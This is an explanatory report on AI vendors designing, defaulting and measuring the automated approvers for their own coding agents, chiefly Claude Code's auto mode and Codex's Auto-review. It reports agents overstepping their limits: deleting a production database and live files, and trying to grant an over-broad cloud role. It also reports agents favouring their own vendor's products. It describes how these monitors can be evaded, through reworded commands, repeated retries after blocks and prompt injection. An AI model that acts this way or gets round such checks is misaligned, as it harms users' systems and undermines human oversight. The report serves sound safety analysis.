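# Conflicts of interest when AI companies supply the safety controls for their own products

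## What is the conflict of interest, and which safety features does it concern?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer or servers. The company that makes and sells it, the vendor, usually also designs its safety controls, chooses their default settings, tests them and publishes the results. Until 14 August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve actions one at a time. From that date, new sessions on several subscription plans started in "auto mode", in which Anthropic's own software approves or blocks each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) defends the change with studies that Anthropic ran itself or paid others to run.

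Anthropic gave safety and output as reasons. It said that auto mode had blocked more dangerous commands than people did, and that business customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Both claims may well be true, but people also use an agent more when it works longer without interruption, and Anthropic sells that use. The company therefore stood to gain from deciding that the control was safe enough. OpenAI is in the same position with Auto-review, a similar feature of its coding agent, Codex.

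### What a conflict of interest is

Much of the careful thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a drug and also take consulting fees from its maker. Many medical writers now use the definition from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). Thompson distinguished a primary interest, which professional duty fixes (a patient's health, the validity of research), from a secondary interest such as income. A conflict of interest exists where the secondary interest tends to have undue influence on judgements about the primary one. Thompson accepted that income is legitimate and often a necessary part of the work, and objected only to giving it too much weight in decisions. For a coding agent's safety controls, the primary interest is that the agent should not harm its user or anyone else, and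 the secondary interest is revenue from use.

The philosopher Michael Davis, in his commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence", emphasizes that some pressure or loyalty can make even a competent engineer less reliable than usual. His example is a researcher who sits on a grant committee and has applied for one of its grants. The researcher may mark down rival proposals without noticing, or may notice the temptation, try too hard to be fair, and mark them too generously. Nobody, including the researcher, can tell which will happen. By the same reasoning, a vendor that fears looking careless could make its controls too strict.

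The term "conflict of interest" may not apply to a software company. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, the legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects that Thompson's wording omits an element required by law, an obligation to serve someone or perform a role. Without that obligation, there are only conflicting interests, like those between any buyer and seller. A shop that wants to sell more paint, for example, has no conflict of interest. As long as Claude Code asks the user to decide, Anthropic can plausibly compare itself to the shop. The comparison is much weaker once Anthropic's software decides for the user, who then depends on the vendor's judgement. Whether a court would find a legal duty there is a separate question. When the vendor also tests the control, its position closely resembles Rodwin's own example of an institutional conflict, in which an institution evaluates a medicine while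 earning money from its sale.

A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone entrusted with a judgement has another interest that could bias it, whether or not it does. The term is therefore not an accusation, and Rodwin is explicit that a conflict is not in itself misconduct. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, treats finding a conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the person in it. It also explains why conflict-of-interest policies do not simply examine motives. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, especially those of institutions, and by the time a competent judge can show that a decision was bad, the damage may be done.

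A vendor has a conflict of interest even if its intentions are good. If its safety control fails, that does not prove a greedy motive, and linking the failure to the vendor's incentive requires separate evidence. The Ash Center's *Avoiding Conflict over Conflicts of Interest* summarises a later article by Thompson and the political scientist Archon Fung, who reject personal honesty as a defence but also warn against alleging conflicts too readily. Their example is an economist whom ethics rules kept from working on student-loan policy because she had a student loan, as tens of millions of Americans do.

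### Why disclosure does not remove it

Anthropic disclosed part of its conflict in its August article, which states that it commissioned one outside evaluation and hired the testers for another study. Experiments suggest that people correct poorly for conflicts disclosed to them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers, some of whom earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it, so they ended up worse off than guessers who were not told of the conflict.

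*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers could win a prize by steering people towards a die roll worth less than half as much as the alternative. Among people who received that bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser kept quiet about the prize, and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but they felt that refusing it would look like an accusation. This effect probably does not carry over to software, since readers can ignore a vendor's blog post without refusing anyone in person, and people followed the bad advice less often when they could choose in private. Disclosure has another limit that does carry over, which is that a reader who learns that a vendor paid for a study still doesn't know how many percentage points to subtract from its result.

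Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have reputations to protect or when clients can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, whereas biased advisers in ordinary life often believe their own advice. Bias may be easier to detect in vendors' safety figures than in doctors' advice, because others can check a published error rate if they have access to the product.

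### Five roles over one control

To say that a vendor "provides" a safety control is to run together five jobs, and each leaves a different opening for bias.

1. Designing the control. The vendor decides what the software looks for and how sure it must be before it blocks an action, and could demand so much certainty that it rarely interrupts anyone.
2. Setting the default. A default governs everyone who never opens the settings, so a vendor could choose whichever mode brings the most use.
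3. Deciding what the control covers. Some actions never reach it: in Claude Code, as *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes, file operations that the product already allows inside the working folder skip auto mode's check. A vendor could leave awkward cases outside and score well on the rest.
4. Measuring it. Whoever picks the test cases can pick easy ones, even by accident. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper about a tool that intercepts agents' actions, warns of "self-refereeing", where one team builds both the tool and its test, and the test comes to reflect the tool's strengths.
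5. Reporting the measurements. A vendor could publish the flattering number and leave out the one that belongs beside it.

An outside laboratory can take over the measuring while the vendor keeps the other four jobs. How much difference this makes depends on who chose and paid the laboratory. If the vendor did, the test is commissioned. An independent test is one that the vendor neither paid for nor directed. Vendors do not always make this distinction. In its August article, Anthropic called a test by the firm Trajectory Labs "an independent evaluation" and, two paragraphs later, said that it had commissioned the test.

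### What coding agents can damage

Coding agents act on real systems, often with their users' own passwords. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which runs a platform for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, contributed to the damage because its systems wiped the backups once the main database had gone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that Claude Code, while clearing out a test copy, followed links back to the originals and deleted 48,218 live files. That story deserves less weight because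 it rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

A safety control can itself create files that leak secrets, meaning passwords and access keys. When a user answers a Claude Code permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", the product saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews's *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reported in November 2026 that the security company Apiiro had found 2,539 secrets in such files on the code-sharing site GitHub.

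Agents can also weaken security settings, sometimes even when the task is innocent. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

Unlike the cases above, prompt injection involves an attacker, who hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists web pages, the output of other tools and comments on proposed code changes among the places where such instructions can appear. An injected instruction can lead to any of the harms already described.

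### The controls themselves

The most familiar safeguard for an AI agent is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action, such as deleting a folder, before the agent carries it out. Its weakness is that users who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, though the figure alone doesn't show whether users are tired or the commands are harmless.

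An automated approver is a model or program that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode and Auto-review are automated approvers.

Users can also decide on some actions in advance, using allow rules that always permit them or deny rules that always forbid them. Allow rules are easy to write too broadly. For example, a rule that permits every command beginning with "python" permits nearly anything, including a Python program that deletes the folder.

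A hook runs the user's own program before the tool takes an action, so that the program can block the action. *Shall We Approve?* used a hook in Claude Code to send proposed actions to a separate approver, and made that approver the only check on them. Someone other than the vendor then decides which actions to allow, though the vendor still supplies the hook.

A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files and network addresses the agent can reach, and it involves no judgement about individual actions. If the folder lies outside the boundary, the deletion fails even if the user has approved it.

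### Counting the errors

An approver's miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Its false-block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it stops. The dangerous commands in the table come from the experiment with hired testers that Anthropic reported in August. The article gives no matching count for harmless commands, so the last row is invented to show the arithmetic.

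| Who or what decides | Commands | Blocked | Let through | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 dangerous | 143 | 910 | Miss rate: 910 / 1,053 = 86.4% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous | 937 | 116 | Miss rate: 116 / 1,053 = 11.0% |
| Invented approver | 1,000 harmless | 20 | 980 | False-block rate: 20 / 1,000 = 2.0% |

Neither rate means much alone, because a program can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false-block rate of zero by blocking nothing. The rates also depend on how warnings are counted. The tool in *AgentTrust* can issue a warning instead of a block. The paper's formulas count a warning as a miss if the tool should have blocked the action, and as a false positive if the tool should have allowed it. A vendor that counted warnings as catches would report a lower miss rate for the same software.

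### Should the seller be the judge?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting AI companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that the public should rely on independent assessment. She was speaking about Pentagon contracts, but her argument applies more generally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that safety teams inside the companies can face demands to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further and calls self-evaluation structurally incapable of ensuring safety. A conflict of interest alone can't establish that, because it creates a risk of bias without making bias certain.

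Sellers know more about their products, which is one reason to leave the safety controls to them. Anthropic can study real sessions from users who have agreed to it, and can change auto mode when a test exposes a gap. Outsiders have less access. *Ajar* (2026), which tested several defences for agents, had to measure auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic has not released the source, and could score only the actions the agent attempted. The seller also has a lot to lose if its controls fail. Anthropic runs auto mode as the default for its own staff, and reports that auto mode stopped an agent from destroying training jobs running on hundreds of its processors. Customers who suffer a loss like that can leave. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another experiment with coin jars, suggests that competition for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary.

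Davis accepts that a conflict of interest may be worth tolerating when avoiding it is too burdensome, provided the client gives informed consent and the arrangement does not bring the profession into disrepute. For an automated approver, informed consent would presumably require users to know both error rates.

A vendor's knowledge is a strong reason to have it design a control but a much weaker reason to have it measure how well the control works, because it can share that knowledge with a tester it does not pay. The argument from lost trust depends on customers being able to see a failure and trace it to its source. They notice a false block at once because the agent stops. Most misses probably go unseen, and even a catastrophic one can be blamed on several parties. The founder of PocketOS, for example, blamed Cursor, Anthropic's model and Railway.

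## How do the built-in approval systems decide what a coding agent may do?

Claude Code's Auto mode and Codex's Auto-review each use a second AI model to check some of a coding agent's actions before it takes them. Claude Code applies fixed rules first and sends the actions they don't settle to the second model. Codex confines the agent to a sandbox and reviews only its requests to go outside. The vendor decides which actions the second model reviews and how much doubt is acceptable for approval.

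### One command's path through auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code project and can exist on the user's computer, a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern.

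In the current version of auto mode, which Anthropic documented in November 2026, Claude Code first compares such a command with the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the command, an allow rule lets it run, and an "ask" rule brings up a permission prompt. Programmers usually delete a server's branches with a form of the command "git push", so if a user has allowed every command beginning with those words, Claude Code could delete the branches without the second model checking the command.

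While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, such as those that permit any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or any Python program. Narrower rules stay in force, but according to Anthropic's configuration guide, they can let through a destructive version of a permitted command. Claude Code has a setting, off by default, that sends almost every shell command for review.

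If no rule applies, Claude Code approves some actions automatically. The agent may read and search files, and edit files in the working folder except for certain protected ones. Anthropic says these edits aren't reviewed because users can inspect them afterwards through version control, which records changes to a project. Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the working folders.

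Deleting branches on a server fits none of these categories, so the command goes to the classifier, the model that decides whether to allow or block it. The classifier first gives only a yes or no, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. According to Anthropic, auto mode would block this deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

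The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. Hard denies block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets to an outside destination.
2. Soft denies block destructive actions such as production deployments, unless an exception or the user's wishes override them.
3. Exceptions then release some of those actions, such as installing software that the project already lists.
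4. A direct and specific request from the user releases the rest. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history, but asking for exactly that does.

The user can carry out an action covered by a hard deny only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. A hard deny is a sentence that the classifier model interprets, so it works only when the classifier recognises that the rule covers the action. Claude Code applies the deny rules in the user's settings before the classifier runs, so they don't depend on a model's judgement. But these rules match the text of a command, and an agent can often write the same command another way.

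### What the classifier does not see

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes everything the agent has written in its own words, because the agent could otherwise argue for its action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed to it.

Anthropic also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of a web page, because they can contain prompt injections. A separate scanner checks those results and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

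Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the results of its actions, it can't determine whether an agent cancelling a computing job that the user never named found the job in a list or made up its name. But when Anthropic included the messages and results, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach. When it was shown only the actions, the classifier missed the least overreach but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since added back a little information. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

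That account applies to checks that Claude Code itself sends. In newer versions, Anthropic's servers can review actions as part of the session's ordinary requests to the model. If the server takes on a review but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change either limit.

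Automated jobs often have nobody present to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended job when it reached either limit. By November, it refused the blocked action and let the agent continue. This keeps a few mistaken blocks from ending a long job, but it also gives a misguided agent more chances to find a version of the action that the classifier will allow.

### Where Anthropic set the threshold

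The engineering post gives separate error rates for the first stage and for the full system. The harmless test actions came from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. The 52 dangerous ones came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. Anthropic generated the attempted data leaks for the test.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
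|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged, so it can release actions but cannot catch any that the first missed. Adding it cut false blocks from roughly 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions. It also more than doubled the miss rate on the real cases and tripled it on the synthetic leaks.

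Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering figure. The figure is imprecise because it corresponds to nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, which suggests it is an average over repeated runs. Somebody had noticed all 52 of these actions, and the classifier may do better or worse on actions that nobody notices. The classifier has also changed since March, so these rates describe an early version.

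In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

If Anthropic had shipped only the first stage, users would have had a stricter control, but it would have stopped about one harmless action in 12, and many users would probably have switched it off. A vendor that cared only about safety might therefore have added the second stage too. Fewer interruptions also tend to increase use, however, and the published rates can't show which reason was decisive.

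Anthropic has since added rules and relaxed at least one. In March, it listed more than 20 actions that the classifier blocked by default. By November the list had over 40, and the additions included disabling a test that guards a security feature. According to the March post, auto mode blocks pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, because doing so can bypass review by colleagues. According to the November documentation, auto mode allows such pushes by default, though the classifier still checks the content of the change for things like secrets, and a project can protect the branch itself.

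### Auto-review: the sandbox comes first

In Codex's standard configuration, the agent can read files, edit files in a designated folder and run commands on the user's computer, but it has no network access. It must ask for approval to do anything else. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, as of May 2026, the auto-review feature changes who reviews these requests but not what the agent can do without asking.

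Deleting branches on a server requires the network, so that command would go to the reviewer. Deleting unsaved work in the project folder generally would not, because the sandbox permits it. Auto mode, by contrast, sends destructive shell commands to its classifier even when they affect only the project folder, but it doesn't require a sandbox. Claude Code has a sandbox that users can turn on separately. Without it, a command that the classifier wrongly approves can access anything the user's account can.

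*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how auto-review reduces interruptions with a snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

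The snapshot shows how much friction Auto-review removes, though OpenAI warns that the ratios vary with the task and configuration. It doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were right, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did harm. OpenAI also reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions as a usability measure. This rate doesn't measure safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would reach 100%. OpenAI measured safety separately, on synthetic cases.

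The reviewer is a Codex agent. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant actions and their results, and the request itself, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up, though OpenAI says it rarely does. OpenAI shows its reviewer two things that Anthropic deliberately withholds: the agent's own account of its work and the results of its actions. This lets the reviewer check more of the background, but it also gives a persuasive agent or a planted instruction a way to influence the reviewer. OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, though the company doesn't attribute them to what the reviewer is shown.

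At release, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues note that more powerful models are better at spotting risk and at understanding what the user wanted. The vendor therefore also sets the strength of the control when it chooses the model, presumably weighing accuracy against speed and cost.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. It ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's March post describes a similar instruction against workarounds, but in October the company removed a recent addition to its denial message telling Claude that a denial covers the outcome and not only the exact command. The company gave no reason in its changelog.

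After a denial, a user can approve one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can deny it again. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy, which companies and individuals can adapt.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was available only on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval. It reached individual subscribers on the Pro plan in the week of 18 May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In early June, Anthropic extended it to customers who use its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though they still had to switch it on themselves (Anthropic, 2026).

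The 14 August change of default covered Pro, Max and Team users, according to *PSA*, a notice on the news site 9to5Mac (Hall, 2026). Anthropic left Enterprise customers on manual approval at first to give their administrators time to review the change. On 25 September it extended the default to interactive sessions through other cloud providers, and on 28 September to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, including Enterprise. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

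On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It said Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organisations.

On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some automated runs, mainly those through other cloud providers. On 16 October, it returned them to manual mode, in which Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for something to approve it.

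The intended users of auto mode changed between March and August. In its March post, Anthropic said the mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. For someone who reviewed every action carefully, it was "arguably a regression". The August default applied to careful and careless users alike, unless they had already chosen another mode. Anthropic had strengthened the classifier by then, and it justified the change by arguing that few people review carefully, which is a claim about the average user rather than the careful one. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

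A user can change the mode by pressing Shift+Tab during a session, or set a different starting mode for one session, one project or every session on a machine. Administrators can choose the starting mode for a whole organisation, or remove auto mode so that nobody can select it. A project's own settings file can also set the starting mode for terminal sessions. If the file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores that value and uses the built-in default instead of the user's own setting. That default is now usually auto mode, so a downloaded project could still start a session in auto mode for a user who had chosen manual.

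Some features of Claude Code encourage users to choose auto mode. Many users who have set a different default get a one-time prompt asking whether they want to switch. In manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve it and turn on auto mode. When the agent presents a plan, the first option is normally to approve it and continue in auto mode. Users can decline, but those who are tired of prompts will often see an option to avoid them in the prompt itself.

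### Who pays for the check

Each review uses a model, which costs money. At launch, users paid this cost, which Help Net Security reported might be small. On 7 August, a week before the default changed, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the classifier. In November, separate classifier calls still counted towards usage for Enterprise customers and those who pay by volume. There are no separate calls when Anthropic's servers do the review within the session's own requests.

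Free checks give users one less reason to turn the control off. But the vendor pays for every review, so it has a reason to review fewer actions or use a cheaper model. Anthropic's two-stage design saves money because most actions pass the first stage and never trigger the slower reasoning. The company openly says that the design is meant to save money as well as improve accuracy.

Since October, users have been able to choose a different model for the checks that Claude Code itself sends. The setting doesn't affect reviews on Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic picks the model.

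### A vendor's model checking its own agent

OpenAI argues that the agent doing the work shouldn't also approve it. The main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues reason that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A reviewer that only decides whether an action should run is under less of that pressure. Making the decision a separate step also makes it easier to evaluate and improve. Trębacz and colleagues don't claim that this protects against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

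This is a good argument for having a separate model review the agent's actions, but the separation doesn't remove the vendor's conflict of interest, because the same company supplies both models and the reviewer's default policy. Models from one company may also share weaknesses, in which case the reviewer would tend to miss the agent's mistakes.

A more direct worry is that a model might favour its own company's products. *The Quiet Bundling*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, across about 3,600 decisions. The researchers first asked each agent to grade 25 pieces of Python code, which they labelled at random as the work of Claude, Codex or a human, or left unlabelled. They found that neither agent meaningfully favoured its own company, though both gave slightly higher marks to code labelled as human-written.

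The agents did favour their own companies when they had to choose a supplier. In the second experiment, each had to add an AI feature to a program, which meant choosing a company's programming interface, the means by which one program calls another. Given a free choice, Claude Code picked Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex picked OpenAI's essentially always. The researchers then described the rival's interface as better, using invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched, while Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88% of runs.

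In a third experiment, the agents had to appoint an AI model as judge in settings such as contract arbitration and election certification. When free to choose, both agents nearly always appointed their own model. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude Code still appointed its own model in 92% of runs.

Much of Claude's preference came from Claude Code, the product around the model. Without Claude Code, the same Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's interface only 22% of the time, and it appointed itself judge in only 7% of runs when the prompt recommended a competitor. In the interface experiment, the model's written reasoning suggested that the likely cause was a description of an Anthropic-related skill in Claude Code's instructions. The description covers when to use the skill and doesn't tell the model to prefer Anthropic, so the bias may well have been accidental. The researchers had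 no such evidence for the judging experiment, and their explanation is more tentative.

None of these experiments tested whether a model approves dangerous actions too readily. Grading is the task closest to an approver's job, and that result is mildly reassuring, although an approver that showed no favouritism could still share the agent's blind spots. Claude Code made a difference to the results, and an approver also works from instructions that its vendor writes. Testing the model underlying auto mode or Auto-review by itself could therefore give quite a different result from testing the product.

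## Does a company that earns from use gain by making its controls weak?

A vendor gains from a weak control if fewer interruptions lead to more paid use, but it loses if it bears the damage from harmful actions the control misses. Whether it gains overall depends on how it charges and who bears that damage.

### How use turns into revenue

Anthropic sells Claude in two main ways. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many customers pay for what they use, measured in tokens (the small units of text or code that a model reads and writes), while individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus ahead of its stock-market listing. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $13 billion out of $16.3 billion, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on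 NASDAQ as $ANT*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft, reports that Anthropic expects consumption to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

An agent that works through the night uses more tokens than one that stops at 10 p.m. to wait for approval, and on a metered plan the customer pays for the extra tokens. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that as agents use more tokens per task, customers pay Anthropic more. But some organisations have already pulled back because of consumption costs, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

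With a flat subscription, extra use costs the vendor money, because the subscriber pays the same fee whether the agent runs for one hour or five, and the vendor pays for the computing. Usage limits cap that expense, and a subscriber who keeps hitting the limit may move to a more expensive plan.

This makes the August change of default harder to explain as an attempt to raise revenue. Anthropic switched its subscribers about six weeks before the customers who pay by volume, and covered the cost of the subscribers' checks itself. A company that only wanted to sell more tokens right away would have started with the customers who pay by volume.

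Subscribers can still bring in more revenue later. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude go on to press for it at work. Customers who stay also tend to spend much more. Based on the company's retention figure, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* calculates that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends roughly $900. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in smooth, uninterrupted work on both kinds of plan, but the benefit from subscriptions is slower and less direct.

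Whether a vendor gains from extra use also depends on its spare computing capacity. Another hour of metered use is almost pure profit if the vendor has already paid for computers that would otherwise stand idle, but it may be a burden if the vendor has run out of them. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on consumption while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this mismatch among the risks in the prospectus. Anthropic seems to have been short of computers in the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), the company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and on $2.0 billion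 of non-cash charges for matching donations.

The pressure to sell more usage is clearer over a longer period. Anthropic has signed commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment to buy. OpenAI, which makes Codex, has postponed its own listing until 2027, so investors have no comparable prospectus for it.

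### What fewer interruptions are worth

Both vendors advertise how rarely their automated approvers interrupt people. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often under Auto-review than under manual approval. These figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic measured the time between interruptions across all use of Claude Code, while OpenAI counted stops and compared them with a manual mode that asks about every request to leave the sandbox.

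Fewer interruptions could let an agent get more work done. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. In manual mode, that agent would probably have stopped at its first permission prompt and waited all night.

It's uncertain how much more work people get done on average with auto mode. Anthropic's figure of about 25% more pull requests covers customers on Team and Enterprise plans, where auto mode was still optional at the time, so users or their employers had chosen to turn it on. Developers who already hand a lot of work to agents are probably the most likely to do so, and they would likely ship more pull requests even without it. A pull request is also only a proposed change, which may be large or trivial, and some teams split the same work into more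 of them than others do.

The change of default offers a better test, because many subscribers moved to auto mode on 14 August without asking for it. Anthropic could compare their output before and after that date with the output of customers whose default hadn't yet changed, which would remove much of the self-selection problem.

All of these figures come from the vendors, and none measures revenue. Anthropic's total sales more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 and grew by 47% in the third, when auto mode became the default. But new models, rivals' releases and shortages of computing power all affected those totals, so they don't show whether auto mode raised revenue.

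### A simple model of the vendor's choice

If an approver misses a dangerous action, the resulting harm may fall on the user, the user's customers or a stranger. The vendor bears some share of that harm, *s*, through refunds, legal claims and lost business. If the approver blocks a harmless action, the user loses time, and the vendor bears some share of that loss, *k*, mainly through reduced use and irritated customers.

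Suppose that each missed action does harm *H* and each needless block costs *B*. Society as a whole then wants to keep this total as low as possible:

missed actions × *H* + needless blocks × *B*

The vendor, if it cares only about its own costs, wants to minimise a different total:

*s* × missed actions × *H* + *k* × needless blocks × *B*

Dividing the vendor's total by *k* doesn't change which setting it prefers, but it shows that the vendor treats each harm as if it were *s*/*k* times its real size. The vendor therefore sets the control too loose when *s* is smaller than *k* and too strict when *s* is larger. When the two shares are equal, it makes the right choice, even if it bears only a hundredth of the harm and a hundredth of the loss from needless blocks.

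Either share can be greater than 1. If an agent deletes a small company's database and the incident makes the news, the vendor could lose more in sales than the company lost in data. The vendor would then have reason to be too cautious.

### An example with Anthropic's two settings

The error rates Anthropic published in March allow a rough estimate of this. Using auto mode's first stage alone is the stricter setting, because the second stage can only release actions that the first has stopped. The table applies the error rates for each setting to 10,000 actions, assuming 10 are dangerous.

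| | Both stages | First stage alone | Effect of the stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions let through, out of 10 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 1.04 fewer |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 40 | 849 | 809 more |

The stricter setting prevents about 1.04 harms and adds about 809 needless blocks. Society is better off with it if one harm is worse than about 778 needless blocks (809 divided by 1.04).

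Suppose a vendor bears a tenth of the harm but the full cost of needless blocks (*s* = 0.1, *k* = 1). It would choose the stricter setting only if one harm cost more than about 7,780 needless blocks. If each needless block wastes $2 of a developer's time, the stricter setting is better for society once the typical harm exceeds about $1,560, but the vendor wouldn't choose it until the typical harm exceeds about $15,600.

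The vendor's bias affects its choice only between those two points. If the typical missed action does $500 of damage, both society and the vendor prefer the looser setting. If it does $100,000 of damage, both prefer the stricter one. So when a vendor has only two settings to choose from, a real conflict of interest can leave its choice unchanged. If the setting were continuously adjustable, almost any imbalance would move it a little.

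### How far to trust the numbers

The figure of 10 dangerous actions is an assumption, and the thresholds depend heavily on it. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, society's threshold rises to about 7,790 blocks per harm. If 100 are dangerous, it falls to about 77. The tenfold gap between society's threshold and the vendor's stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of *k* to *s*.

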